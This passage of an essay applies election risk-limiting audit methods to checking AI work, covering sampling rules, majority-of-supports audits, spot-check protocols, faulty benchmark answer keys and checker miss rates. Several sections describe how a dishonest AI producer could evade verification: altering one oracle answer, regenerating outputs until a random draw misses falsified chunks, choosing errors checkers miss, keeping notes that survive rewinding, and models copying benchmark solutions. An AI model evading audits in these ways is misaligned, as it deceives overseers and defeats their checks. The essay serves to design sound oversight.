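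This freedom lets auditors use an AI system without trusting it. Shekhar and colleagues imagine a system that reads receipts and databases and scores how badly each transaction is likely to be misstated. Its accuracy on a new company's records is unknown, so its scores cannot support a conclusion by themselves, but they can influence which transactions the auditor draws. Good scores reduce the number of transactions a person must examine, while the method gradually stops using scores that turn out to be unrelated to the errors. The error guarantee holds in both cases. Auditors of AI work could likewise use a second system to flag suspicious units, then draw those units more often.

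Election auditors have also borrowed a sampling method from accountants. Hall and colleagues describe audits in which a batch of ballots is drawn with probability proportional to the largest error it could contain, much as financial auditors sample accounts in proportion to their dollar value.

Units that look alike can also differ in weight. Suppose that 1,000 of the tenants had a lawyer and 620 of them won, while 4,980 of the other 9,000 won. The claim is that tenants with lawyers won more often, by 62% to 55.3%. One wrong label changes the win rate by a tenth of a percentage point in the small group but only a ninetieth of a point in the large one. As few as 67 wrong labels could therefore erase the difference if they were all in the small group, compared with 600 in the large one. At a 5% risk limit, auditors who sampled evenly from all 10,000 rulings would need to check about 440 without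 finding an error. If they sampled in proportion to weight, half of the draws would come from each group, and about 90 would be enough.

### Claims that need every unit to be right

Some claims can absorb no error. An AI system might report that none of 10,000 supply contracts lets the supplier raise prices without notice, and one overlooked clause would make that false. Similarly, one invalid step in a mathematical proof can leave the theorem unproved.

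Suppose that b of N units are bad, and the auditors draw s different units at random. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are C(N, s) possible samples, and C(N − b, s) of them contain no bad unit. The probability of missing every bad unit is therefore

C(N − b, s) / C(N, s).

With one bad unit, this simplifies to (N − s)/N, so the chance of finding it is s/N. To have a 95% chance of finding the one bad contract among 10,000, the auditors must read 9,500. The table shows how quickly the required sample shrinks when more units must be bad for the claim to be false.

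| Bad units among 10,000 | Units to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 7,764 |
| 10 | 2,588 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 600 | 49 |

The last two rows match the claims that tenants won more than 55% of the cases and that they won most of them. When the number of bad units is in this range, the required sample is roughly 3N/b.

A better statistical test would not help auditors detect a single bad unit, because a sample that misses it is identical to a sample from flawless work.

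Auditors can still refute such a claim with a small sample. A vote count's outcome can be correct even if the sample contains a few errors, but one contract with an overlooked clause disproves the claim. If the system overlooks the clause in 1% of the contracts, reading about 300 will probably reveal at least one of them. If the auditors read 300 and find none, they have good evidence that the system missed the clause in fewer than 1% of the contracts, but up to 99 could still contain it.

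The auditors could report that weaker statement instead. "Fewer than 1% of these contracts contain the clause" is a threshold claim, and reading 294 contracts without finding the clause would confirm it at a 5% risk limit. This may be enough for someone estimating a company's exposure to price rises, but it would be of little use to a buyer who needs to know whether a specific supplier can double its price.

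### Claims that need only some of their supports

Other conclusions rest on several findings and would hold even if some of them were wrong. Suppose the 10,000 rulings come from five regions, and the AI system reports that tenants won most cases in most regions. Its labels put tenants ahead in all five, but the conclusion needs only three. If the auditors tried to confirm all five, a near tie in one region could make them read every ruling there, even though the conclusion would hold without that region.

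Parliamentary elections have the same structure, because a party that has won a majority of the seats can govern even if officials have miscounted a few of the others. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic, 2026) gives an audit for this kind of claim. The audit starts with a separate anytime-valid test in each seat, which produces an evidence value like the gambler's fortune T.

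Let n be the number of seats the party reportedly won and r the number it needs for a majority. If it won fewer than r of those n seats, at least n − r + 1 of the reported wins are false. The auditors multiply the n − r + 1 smallest evidence values and accept that the party won a majority when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the risk limit.

Suppose the evidence values for the five regions are 1.5, 3, 5, 40 and 60. Here n is 5 and r is 3, so the auditors multiply the three smallest:

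1.5 × 3 × 5 = 22.5.

At a 5% risk limit the threshold is 20, so the conclusion passes. Only two regions, with values of 40 and 60, would have passed by themselves. The other three each provide weak evidence, but if tenants had won fewer than three regions, the reported result would be false in at least three of the five. The auditors don't know which three, so they assume the worst case, which is the three with the least evidence.

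The guarantee follows from the same gambling argument as before. A gambler who stakes all the proceeds of one fair game on a separate fair game is still playing a fair game overall. If the reported results in three regions are false, the product of their evidence values has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The product of the three smallest values can never be larger than that product, so its chance of reaching 20 is also at most 5%. When the conclusion passes, the auditors know, at the stated risk, that it holds in at least three regions, but not which three.

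The result depends heavily on how many supports the claim needs. If the conclusion needed four of the five regions, the auditors would multiply only the two smallest values and get 4.5, which fails. If it needed all five, they would use only the smallest value, 1.5. If it needed only one, they would multiply all five and get 54,000.

In 2019, Mohanty and colleagues proposed auditing the majority instead of every seat, but they combined the evidence less efficiently. Freestone and colleagues show that this earlier method compares the same product with a higher threshold. With three values and a 5% risk limit, the threshold is about 540 instead of 20, so the five regions would not have passed.

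#### Where to draw next

The auditors can look at the evidence so far and decide where to draw next. Freestone and colleagues compare four approaches:

- The non-adaptive scheme draws one ballot from every seat in each round.
- The greedy scheme draws only from the seats with the least evidence, because those hold down the product.
- The filtered scheme considers the n − r + 1 weakest seats but skips any that the party has probably lost. It estimates the probability that the party truly won each seat and leaves out those at or below 1%.
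- The greedy filtered scheme applies the same filter to the greedy scheme's choice of seats.

The filter matters because evidence for a false result tends to shrink as the auditors draw more ballots. Suppose tenants really lost the region with an evidence value of 1.5, and further sampling reduces that value to 0.1. The product of the three smallest values then falls to 1.5. The auditors can't drop that region from the calculation, but they can stop sampling it and sample the other two weak regions instead. If the values for both of those regions reach 15, the product returns to 22.5. The estimated probabilities only determine which regions the auditors sample, so a poor estimate wastes effort without raising the risk.

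Freestone and colleagues simulated polling audits of India's 2014 general election, in which the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) won 282 of 543 seats and needed 272 for a majority. Voters in those 282 seats cast about 282 million ballots. An audit meant to confirm all 282 wins examined about 250 million of them, while audits meant to confirm only the majority typically needed a few hundred thousand. The paper bases its claim of an almost thousandfold reduction on this comparison.

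Part of that saving comes from the choice of comparison. The audit of all 282 wins kept drawing ballots from every seat until the closest one, with a margin of about 0.04%, had passed. An audit that stopped drawing from each seat once that seat had passed would have needed fewer ballots. The paper also gives a comparison with an audit that concentrated on the 272 seats with the largest reported margins and needed about five million ballots. The saving over that audit is still more than tenfold.

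The researchers also made some reported wins false by swapping the votes of the winner and the runner-up in the closest seats. With five false seats, the most aggressive greedy scheme's sample grew from about 400,000 ballots to 3.8 million, because it kept sampling seats that the BJP had lost. The filtered schemes did best in that case. A greedy scheme that sampled three seats beyond the minimum did best when every reported win was true.

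The method requires someone to state the combination of supports before the audit. Freestone and colleagues note that it does not apply when parties negotiate a coalition after the election, because nobody knows during the audit which seats will make up the majority. An AI report that gives five arguments for a conclusion has the same problem if it doesn't say how many of them the conclusion needs. The auditors would have to get that number before drawing a sample, since anyone who chose it afterwards could choose one that passes.

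### Supports that share data or a model

Multiplication is valid for parliamentary seats because each seat has its own ballots and auditors sample them separately. It can fail if two tests use the same sampled units.

Suppose two supports are both false, and their tests use the same sequence of rulings. Each ruling is equally likely to multiply both evidence values by 1.18 or both by 0.82. Neither value grows on average, since the average of 1.18 and 0.82 is 1. But multiplying the two values together counts each ruling twice, as if the tests were independent. Each ruling multiplies the product by 1.18² or 0.82², and the average of those is 1.032. The product therefore grows by about 3% per ruling on average, and after 100 rulings its expected value is about 24, even though both supports are false.

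The average of several fair games is still a fair game, even when they share every draw. Freestone and colleagues point to AWAIRE, an audit of ranked-choice elections, which averages its evidence values for this reason. If the evidence for the five regions had come from shared draws, the auditors would have to average the three smallest values, which gives about 3.2, far short of 20. They could instead draw a separate random sample for each support, even from the same pile of documents, and multiply the values. This takes more checking but makes the draws independent again.

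Sharing one AI model across the supports is a problem if that model is the checker. Suppose it examines the drawn units for all five supports and always misreads one kind of ruling in the tenants' favour. All five evidence values will be too high, and multiplying them counts one fault as five separate confirmations. Averaging does not fix this, because each value is already wrong. Sharing is less of a problem if the model only produced the labels. A lawyer who checks separate random samples against the rulings can find the model's errors wherever they are, so the auditors can still multiply the values.

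Shared evidence can also change the claim itself. Suppose an AI writes a report with five arguments that a river's fish population is falling, all based on the same sensor data. The AI may claim that any three arguments are enough, but a faulty sensor would undermine all five. The claim should therefore be that the sensor data are sound and at least three of the arguments hold. The soundness of the data is a separate assertion that must pass, however many arguments there are.

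### When spot checks are enough

Computer scientists have studied the same problem for computations that depend on an oracle, meaning an outside source such as human judgement or a database. The checker can also query the oracle, but the aim is to use far fewer queries than the computation did.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that spot checks can be enough if the computation is robust. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If the reported output is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers that produced it must therefore be wrong. A checker who tests t answers at random then has less than a (1 − ε)ᵗ chance of missing all the wrong ones. This is the missed-error formula for draws with replacement, and about 3/ε checks bring the chance down to 5%.

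One of their protocols needs a number of questions proportional to 1/ε, however large the computation is. It has three steps:

1. The AI system publishes a digital fingerprint of its full list of questions and answers, so that it cannot change the list later.
2. It gives a short cryptographic proof that it has a list matching the fingerprint and that those answers lead to the reported output. The checker doesn't have to read the list.
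3. The checker picks random positions in the list, the system reveals the entries there, and the checker puts the same questions to the oracle.

The last two steps resemble a comparison audit, which adds up the machine's readings and checks a random few against the paper ballots. The cryptographic version protects only against a system with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that hold against unlimited computing power, but these require more work from the checker.

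Robustness is harder to achieve if later questions depend on earlier answers. An AI research agent may use one document to choose the next. If it misreads the first, it may choose the wrong documents and reach a false conclusion even if it reads all of them correctly. Chen and colleagues' definition counts this as one wrong answer, since each later answer is right for the question the agent asked. A long chain of dependent steps can therefore be as fragile as a claim that needs every unit to be right.

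Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and an output that a few mistakes could change would mean little. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by having several people answer each question and taking the majority answer.

This kind of redundancy does not make it easier to check a claim that needs every unit to be right. Suppose one of a contract's 100 passages is bad. An AI system needs one wrong answer out of 100 to pass the contract as sound. If five people judge each passage and the majority decides, it needs three wrong answers out of 500, which is a smaller fraction. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three, the checker would have to examine 316 of the 500 answers, compared with 95 of the 100 before. Asking more people protects against individual mistakes,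 but one bad passage is still enough to make the whole claim false.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no general protocol can avoid this problem. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) explains why. A dishonest system can change one of the oracle's answers and carry out the rest of the computation honestly. Every step then follows correctly from the one before, so the checker can discover the change only by asking the oracle that same question. A checker who asks far fewer questions than the computation did will probably never ask it. According to the paper, the impossibility result holds even if the checker can question the system at length and the system has limited computing power.

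The result covers arbitrary oracles, but some sources have properties that a checker can use. Chen and colleagues show that one question is enough if the oracle's answers all lie on a suitable low-degree polynomial, because a false set of answers would differ from the true one almost everywhere. Goldwasser and Kalai consider sources that attach a digital signature to every answer. The AI system can then prove that it used only genuine answers, so the checker does not have to consult the source, even if one answer could change the output.

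Signatures suit databases better than human judgement. A signature proves that the source gave an answer but not that the answer is true, and the source must have answered every query the computation made. For a lawyer's signed readings to support the claim about tenants, the lawyer would first have to read all 10,000 rulings.

### Whose margin the checker uses

Chen and colleagues' paper requires the computation to be robust on every possible input. This excludes a simple majority vote, because one answer can change the result when the vote is nearly tied. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the condition slightly by requiring robustness only on the input being checked, just as an election audit depends on the margin of that particular election. The number of questions to the oracle is still proportional to 1/ε, and the method still can't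 check a claim that one wrong answer could change.

Their main contribution is to reduce the checker's other work. The checker saves a copy of the AI system's state and restores it before each question, so the system cannot adapt its answer to questions it has already received. This replaces the cryptography, but it fails if the system can store notes somewhere the checker does not reset.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small image classifier that received only six of an image's pixels at a time. The computation queried it on many random sets of six pixels and reported whether a majority of the answers supported a given digit. The computation used between 256 and about 67 million queries. Because ε stayed close to 0.31, the checker needed about 76 queries in every case, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false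 result.

The experiment's conditions favoured the method. The researchers chose 50 images on which the vote was not close, and they could calculate ε exactly because they had all of the classifier's answers. They also point out that for a plain majority, a checker could estimate the result without the AI system's help by asking the oracle a similar number of random questions, as a polling audit does. The protocol is useful for computations that process the answers further or use earlier answers to choose later questions, but the experiment included neither.

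A checker who has not seen all the true answers cannot calculate how robust the true result is. Election auditors instead use the reported margin, which they can calculate from the machines' readings alone. The reported outcome can be wrong only if the errors add up to at least that margin, whatever the true margin is. Auditors of AI work can do the same if they have the full list of the system's judgements and a rule for deriving the conclusion from it. If the system read thousands of pages and wrote a paragraph, they have neither, and they would have to construct both before they could say how large a sample they need.

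## Securing the record, the checker and the random draw

The stopping rules work only if the paper ballots accurately record the votes, the people reading them can recognise errors, and nobody can predict or influence which ballots are drawn. The calculations don't reveal whether these conditions hold. A sample can show no errors even when the ballots are forged or, in an audit of AI work, when the answer key is wrong.

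### Accounting for every unit

Before an audit begins, Lindeman and Stark want convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots. Without it, they write, the audit "might be mere theater". Appel and Stark warn in *Evidence-Based Elections* that a full hand count of unreliable paper ballots could even replace the right winner with the wrong one.

A compliance audit examines the record itself. Officials check that the number of ballots sent to each polling place equals the number that came back voted, spoiled or unused, and that no polling place returned more ballots than it had voters' signatures. They also compare the seals on the ballot boxes with the logged seal numbers, and review custody logs and surveillance video. All the counts should come from the paper, because operators sometimes scan a box twice or skip one, and a list of ballots taken from the voting system would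 repeat the mistake.

In the court-rulings example, a file that failed to load is like a skipped box. The auditors should take the number of rulings from the court's register, because the AI system's own log would leave out the same file. Suppose the register lists 10,800 rulings, but the system labelled only 10,000, 5,600 of them for tenants. The auditors can assume the worst and count all 800 missing rulings as wins for landlords. Tenants then lead by 5,600 to 5,200. The diluted margin falls from 12% to 3.7%, and a clean comparison audit at a 10% risk limit needs 130 draws instead of 40. If 1,200 or more rulings were missing, no sample of the labelled rulings could confirm the claim.

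The checker must also read each unit correctly, and Lindeman and Stark want officials to settle the rules for interpreting ballots before the audit starts. Tenancy rulings need such rules too, because some let a tenant stay but order the tenant to pay overdue rent. A lawyer who decides how to classify these mixed rulings only after seeing the system's labels may drift towards agreeing with them.

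### Ballots printed by a machine

Even a complete set of untouched ballots can be wrong if a machine marked them. In some places, voters make their choices on a ballot-marking device, a touchscreen machine that prints a paper ballot for the scanner. Voters can check the printout, but Appel and Stark argue that most don't. They cite a study by Richard DeMillo and colleagues of a 2018 election in Tennessee, where 47% of voters did not look at the printout at all and the rest looked for an average of 3.9 seconds at a ballot with 18 contests. In an experiment, Matthew Bernhard and colleagues programmed the device to change one vote on every ballot, and only 7% of voters noticed.

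Suppose hacked devices change 5% of the votes in one contest, and 7% of the affected voters notice and ask for a fresh ballot. About one voter in 285 complains, and 4.65% of the votes remain altered. Officials cannot tell a faulty device from a mistaken or lying voter, and few would cancel an election over so few complaints. Since the paper ballots now contain the altered votes, even a full hand count would confirm the wrong winner.

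Georgia requires these devices for in-person voting. CITP Blog's *Ballot tabulation by uploading scanned images for OCR is quite insecure* (2026), from Princeton University, points out that the scanners count a QR code on the printout, which voters cannot read. Auditors who read the printed text by hand can catch a code that doesn't match it, but they cannot tell whether the text matches the voter's choice. A ban on counting by QR code was due to start in July 2026, but legislators postponed it until 2028, according to AP's *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* (2026).

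Supporters of the devices reply that many voters do check their printouts, and that hand-marked ballots also have errors. In a state-commissioned study of more than 4,000 Georgia voters in 2020, which the Atlanta Journal-Constitution obtained, 49% looked at their printouts for at least a second and 19% for more than five seconds. Brad Raffensperger, the secretary of state, took this as proof that the printed votes were what voters intended. David Becker, whose organisation had the contract for the study, argued that people marking ballots by hand sometimes choose too many candidates or fill in the wrong oval, and that touchscreens prevent such mistakes.

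Kelley (2026) reports that in July 2026 Raffensperger announced an audit of the scanned images of all 1,111,856 ballots from a June runoff. The audit found 23 discrepancies on the about 32,000 hand-marked ballots and none on the 1,079,408 machine-marked ballots.

This is good evidence that scanners read printed ballots more reliably, but auditors cannot tell from an image of a printout whether it matched the voter's choice. They can find a faint or ambiguous pen mark in an audit sample and count it against the margin, but a false printout looks the same as a correct one. Becker has a point, since a ballot also looks correct when the voter has filled in the wrong oval. But such mistakes are unlikely to favour one candidate by several percentage points, whereas a hacked device could. The newspaper knew of no reports of misprinted ballots in Georgia in 2020, but that is weak evidence that there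 were none, because half the voters looked at their printouts for less than a second or not at all.

Auditors of AI work have the same problem if the system being audited also prepares the material that the checker reads. Some election vendors offer to save work by letting auditors examine digital images of ballots instead of the paper. Appel and Stark reply that auditors would then have to show that errors in the images and in reading them are together too small to change the outcome, which requires examining at least as many paper ballots as auditing the paper directly. They liken reliance on the voting system's own electronic record to "asking a defendant whether he is guilty". A lawyer who checks an AI system's labels against its own summaries, instead of the rulings, has a similar problem. If the system misunderstood who brought an appeal, its summary will probably agree with its incorrect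 label.

### Faulty answer keys

For AI work with definite right answers, the record is often an answer key. In 2026, reviewers found serious faults in several widely used keys.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects. In each task, a model is given a description of a fault and must change the code so that it passes tests the model has not seen. These tests are only a proxy for correctness. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove those with bad tests or unclear instructions.

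OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that were not in the instructions. One set of tests called a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that were not in the instructions.

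OpenAI reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing ones that a model often failed. Those are the most likely to have faulty tests, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. The review found 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500, and did not cover the other 362.

OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 tasks are broken. Some have overly strict tests that reject correct work, so a true claim about a model's skill can fail its audit. Others have tests that check too little and let faulty work pass. These are more dangerous because an audit that relies on them can accept a false claim far more often than its risk limit allows.

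The top model on SWE-Bench Pro passed 587 tasks (80.3%) and failed 144. Human reviewers judged 249 tasks to be broken, so the model must have passed at least 105 of those. Lax tests may explain some of these passes, and copied solutions may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

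Mathematics benchmarks have had similar trouble. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of all the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). Digital Applied (2026) counts 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, leaving 338.

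The corrections raised the models' scores but left their rankings broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The faulty answer key was mostly good enough for ranking models, but not for measuring the share of problems each could solve.

Auditors can allow for a faulty key by subtracting its possible errors from the margin. Suppose a developer claims that a model truly solves more than 70% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and the model passes 80.3%. The claim holds as long as false passes account for less than 10.3 percentage points. The human reviewers found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that checked too little. If every one of those tasks produced a false pass, the margin left for all other errors would be 0.9 points.

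### Checkers who miss errors

People who read ballots by hand also make mistakes. After the 2026 general election, all 23 counties in Wyoming hand-counted 5% of the ballots in certain races. In Campbell County, the auditors found ten discrepancies and attributed all of them to their own hand-count board, according to Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026). Across the state, discrepancies usually occurred because a counter misjudged whether a voter had chosen too many candidates or none.

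Campbell County's errors were false alarms, which a second reading can settle. A missed error is worse, because no one has a reason to look again when the checker agrees with a wrong label. Checkers should therefore judge a unit before they see anyone else's answer. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro formed their own view of each task before they read the AI system's analysis.

If auditors know how often a checker misses errors, they can compensate with a larger sample. Let ε be the share of units that must be wrong for the claim to be false, and β the share of those errors that the checker misses. Each random draw then reveals an error with probability ε(1 − β) instead of ε. The chance that n draws reveal none is

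(1 − ε(1 − β))ⁿ.

For this to be no more than the risk limit α, the number of draws must be about

n ≈ ln(1/α) / (ε(1 − β)).

The clean sample must grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − β). The claim that tenants won most of the 10,000 cases is false only if at least 6% of the labels wrongly favour tenants. At a 5% risk limit, it needs these samples:

| Share of errors the checker misses | Draws needed if the checker finds no errors |
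|---|---|
| 0% | 49 |
| 20% | 61 |
| 50% | 99 |
| 90% | 498 |

The formula works only if β is the miss rate for the errors actually present. Suppose the AI system misread "appeal dismissed" in 600 cases that the tenant had appealed, and the checker is a second AI system that makes the same mistake. For these errors β is 100%, so the checker would miss all 600 even if it read all 10,000 rulings. Yet its measured miss rate could be only 5%, if this kind of error made up 5% of the errors in its trials and it caught every other kind.

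Auditors can estimate β by planting known errors among the units they give the checker. If they plant 59 errors and the checker catches them all, they can conclude with 95% confidence that β is below 5%. The arithmetic is the same as for the 59 clean draws in the financial audit. The chance that this conclusion is wrong adds to the risk of the audit, so auditors who want a total risk of 5% could allow 2.5% for the estimate of β and 2.5% for the audit itself. The planted errors must also resemble the real ones, which is hard to ensure when nobody knows what kinds of mistakes a new system makes.

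A second checker helps only if the two make different mistakes. Two checkers who each miss 20% of errors would both miss 4% if their misses were unrelated. If half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot, they would both miss about 11%. The blind spot accounts for 10 of those 11 percentage points, and adding more checkers with the same blind spot would not reduce them.

#### Measured miss rates

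OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro compared AI-assisted checking with human checking. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. If the engineers were right, and their 249 tasks included all 200 from the AI-assisted review, that review missed 49 of the 249 broken tasks, or about 20%.

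The gap was wider for tests that check too little, the fault that lets bad work pass. The AI-assisted review gave this label to 4.1% of the benchmark, while the engineers gave it to 9.4%, which would imply that the review missed about 56% of these cases. These estimates compare totals, not individual tasks, and the engineers were more likely to give a task several labels, so the true miss rates could be quite different. Still, the choice of checker can greatly affect the support for a claim, such as that a model solves more than 70% of the tasks. The AI-assisted figure would leave 6.2 points of the 10.3-point margin, and the engineers' figure would leave 0.9.

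Both reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged. If the engineers had also examined 59 of the other 445 tasks, chosen at random, and found them all sound, OpenAI could have concluded that fewer than 5% of the 445 were broken.

Human experts miss errors too. Three experts had approved each of the 82 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI later judged faulty. Mathematicians completed FrontierMath's hardest tier, a set of 50 problems, in June 2025, and a year later Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems and removed 7.

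A model that judges its own answers is the most extreme case of a checker that shares the producer's mistakes. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested three small open models on two sets of mathematics problems. They compared each model's verdict on its own answers with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer was right. Each method ranked the answers from most to least suspicious, and they counted how many of the errors were in the top 5%.

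The probes found more errors in all six combinations of model and problem set, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points, so the models' internal activity could help reveal errors that their own verdicts had missed. The probes were less accurate when Gulati and Wunder applied them to the other problem set and also changed some other settings. A miss rate measured on one kind of work may therefore not hold for another.

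### Work beyond the checker's skill

When a checker cannot tell whether a unit is right, auditors can preserve the risk limit by counting that unit as an error of the largest possible size. In the comparison audit of the court rulings at a 10% risk limit, one undecided ruling would count as a two-vote overstatement and raise the required sample from 40 to 99. If the lawyer cannot decide 6% or more of the rulings, the audit has at most a 10% chance of passing, however good the labels are.

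This safeguard fails if the checker is confident and wrong. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians ran a test called First Proof, using ten research problems they had solved but not published. Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) reports that they encrypted their solutions before releasing the problems, so AI systems could not have copied the answers. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that existing AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems when the organisers tested them, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI then published attempts by a newer model. Its chief scientist, relying on feedback from experts, thought at least six were probably correct. Mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of those six.

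In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that three have since been withdrawn, all from the group without proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Human readers have to check the manuscripts in that group. According to an account relayed by 24tv.ua (2026), one mathematician tried to read a manuscript on a problem of long-standing interest and found it so unclear that a journal referee should reject it. An unclear proof may still be correct, so auditors would count this manuscript as undecided but would have to treat it as wrong.

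### Fixing the output before the draw

Pennsylvania's counties submit their totals before the random draw so that they cannot adjust the totals to pass the audit. Appel and Stark cite a case in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, where officials learned which precincts they would have to recount and then altered those precincts' tallies so that the recount would find no discrepancies.

Officials can also let the public confirm that nobody changed the results after the draw. After its June 2026 runoff, Georgia hand-counted 401 batches of ballots and released the machine tallies for every batch in the state. A state official had posted a digital fingerprint of the tally file on 25 June, so anyone could confirm that the released tallies were the ones the audit began with (The Citizen, *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count*, 2026). In Merced County, the auditors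 simply posted the software's readings of the ballots on a website before the audit started.

Observers should be able to check the random draw. Lindeman and Stark recommend a physical source of randomness, such as dice, and contributions from several people, so that a single honest participant can stop the others from rigging it. In Merced, each of the four people present supplied two digits of the starting number. A published algorithm then turned that number into a list of ballots, and anyone could repeat the calculation. Lindeman and Stark advise against drawing slips of paper, using proprietary software such as Excel, or letting officials pick ballots as they please.

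Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, apply the same order to a company that runs a language model for customers, who cannot see whether it used the promised model or a cheaper one. Their method works as follows:

1. The company runs the model and divides the computation into chunks.
2. It publishes a cryptographic commitment to the values that pass between the chunks. Like a fingerprint, the commitment prevents it from changing those values later.
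3. A random draw selects some of the chunks.
4. The company proves that it computed those chunks correctly. It must also prove the first and last chunks, which connect the computation to the customer's question and the answer.

For one small model with 47 chunks, proving seven took 22% of the time needed to prove them all.

Lim and Yong also measured how quickly a company could cheat if the draw depended only on its own commitment. It could prepare a false computation, work out which chunks the draw would select, and keep trying new versions until the selection missed the false chunks. With GPT-2, an early language model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Suppose a producer has falsified a tenth of a long list and the audit samples 59 units. One draw has a 0.2% chance of missing all the false units, since 0.9⁵⁹ is about 0.002. But at 80 attempts a second, the producer would find a version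 that passes in about six seconds on average.

The random number must therefore come from outside the producer, after the auditors have recorded exactly one version of the output. If the producer can register several versions and choose among them later, or choose which past random number to use, it can again search for a favourable draw.

If the output is fixed and the draw is unpredictable, the risk limit covers deliberate errors as well as accidental ones, because the chance of missing them is the same wherever the producer put them. A producer who cheats can still reduce the chance of being caught by making very few errors. In Lim and Yong's largest test, the draw selected three of 161 chunks, so a single false chunk had only a 1.9% chance of being selected. Selecting 20 chunks would raise that chance to 12.4%. If eight chunks were false, a draw of 20 would have about a 66% chance of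 including at least one of them.

A producer who intends to deceive can also choose errors that the checker is likely to miss. A miss rate measured on honest mistakes is then too low, so the auditors should use the rate for the kind of error that is hardest to detect among those they can foresee.

### Adding targeted checks

Auditors often have an idea of where the errors are. Lindeman and Stark let them add ballots chosen for that reason to the random sample, but not use them in place of the random ones, because the chosen ballots provide little evidence about the rest.

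Suppose an AI system flags 500 of the 10,000 rulings as suspicious, and a lawyer reads them all without finding an error that favours tenants. The claim that tenants won most cases would then be false only if at least 600 of the other 9,500 labels were wrong. At a 5% risk limit, the random sample needed to confirm the claim, if it contains no errors, falls from 49 rulings to 46, so reading the 500 flagged rulings saves three draws. If the lawyer instead finds 80 errors that favour tenants, another 520 among the remaining labels would make the claim false, and the required error-free sample rises to 54.

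Targeted checks are more useful for improving the work. Suppose a share π of the answers is wrong, and reviewers examine a share b of all the answers and catch a share R of the errors. Gulati and Wunder show that the error rate among the answers nobody reviewed is

π(1 − R) / (1 − b).

If 10% of the answers are wrong, and reviewing the most suspicious 5% catches 40% of the errors, the error rate among the rest is 6.3%. But reviewers need a set of similar work with known right answers to measure R, and a value from different work may be misleading. Auditors who want to use their suspicions to reduce the random sample can instead give suspicious units a higher chance of selection, with the corrections that Shekhar and colleagues use for financial audits.

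### When the evidence falls short

Appel and Stark insist that an election audit must be able to correct a wrong outcome, either before officials certify the result or afterwards, by revising it. Auditors who cannot fully check a piece of AI work can only decline to accept it.

Auditors also need a rule for missing answers. Lim and Yong note that a company may refuse to continue after seeing which chunks the draw selected, and they treat a refusal separately from acceptance. If auditors replaced the missing unit with another random one, a producer could hide errors by refusing whenever a false unit came up. Counting the missing unit as an error prevents this.

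If auditors list weaker claims in advance, they may still be able to confirm one of them when a stronger claim fails. For example, they could first test whether tenants won more than half the cases and, only if that claim passes, test whether tenants won more than 55%. The chance of accepting any false claim on the list is still at most the risk limit, because the auditors must wrongly accept the earliest false claim before they can test any later one.

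After a failed audit, an AI system can produce a new version within minutes. If 20 wrong outputs are each audited independently with a 5% risk limit, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The same problem arises when a researcher tests 20 false hypotheses.

Auditors can prevent this by dividing the risk limit among the attempts. If they allow 20 attempts at 0.25% each, the chance of accepting any wrong version is at most 5%. For the claim that tenants won most cases, the number of clean draws each attempt needs rises only from 49 to 97, because it depends on the logarithm of the risk limit. If the auditors don't know how many attempts there will be, they can allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving. The total risk never exceeds 5%, and each attempt needs about 11 more clean draws than the one before.

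If the producer resubmits the same output, the auditors should continue the original audit. An anytime-valid test lets them keep drawing, while starting over would discard the evidence against the claim. Lim and Yong also require that a retry stay tied to the original request, without a new draw. A revised output needs a new sample drawn from all its units. The producer will have repaired the errors the auditors found, so the old sample would look clean even if the rest of the work had not changed.

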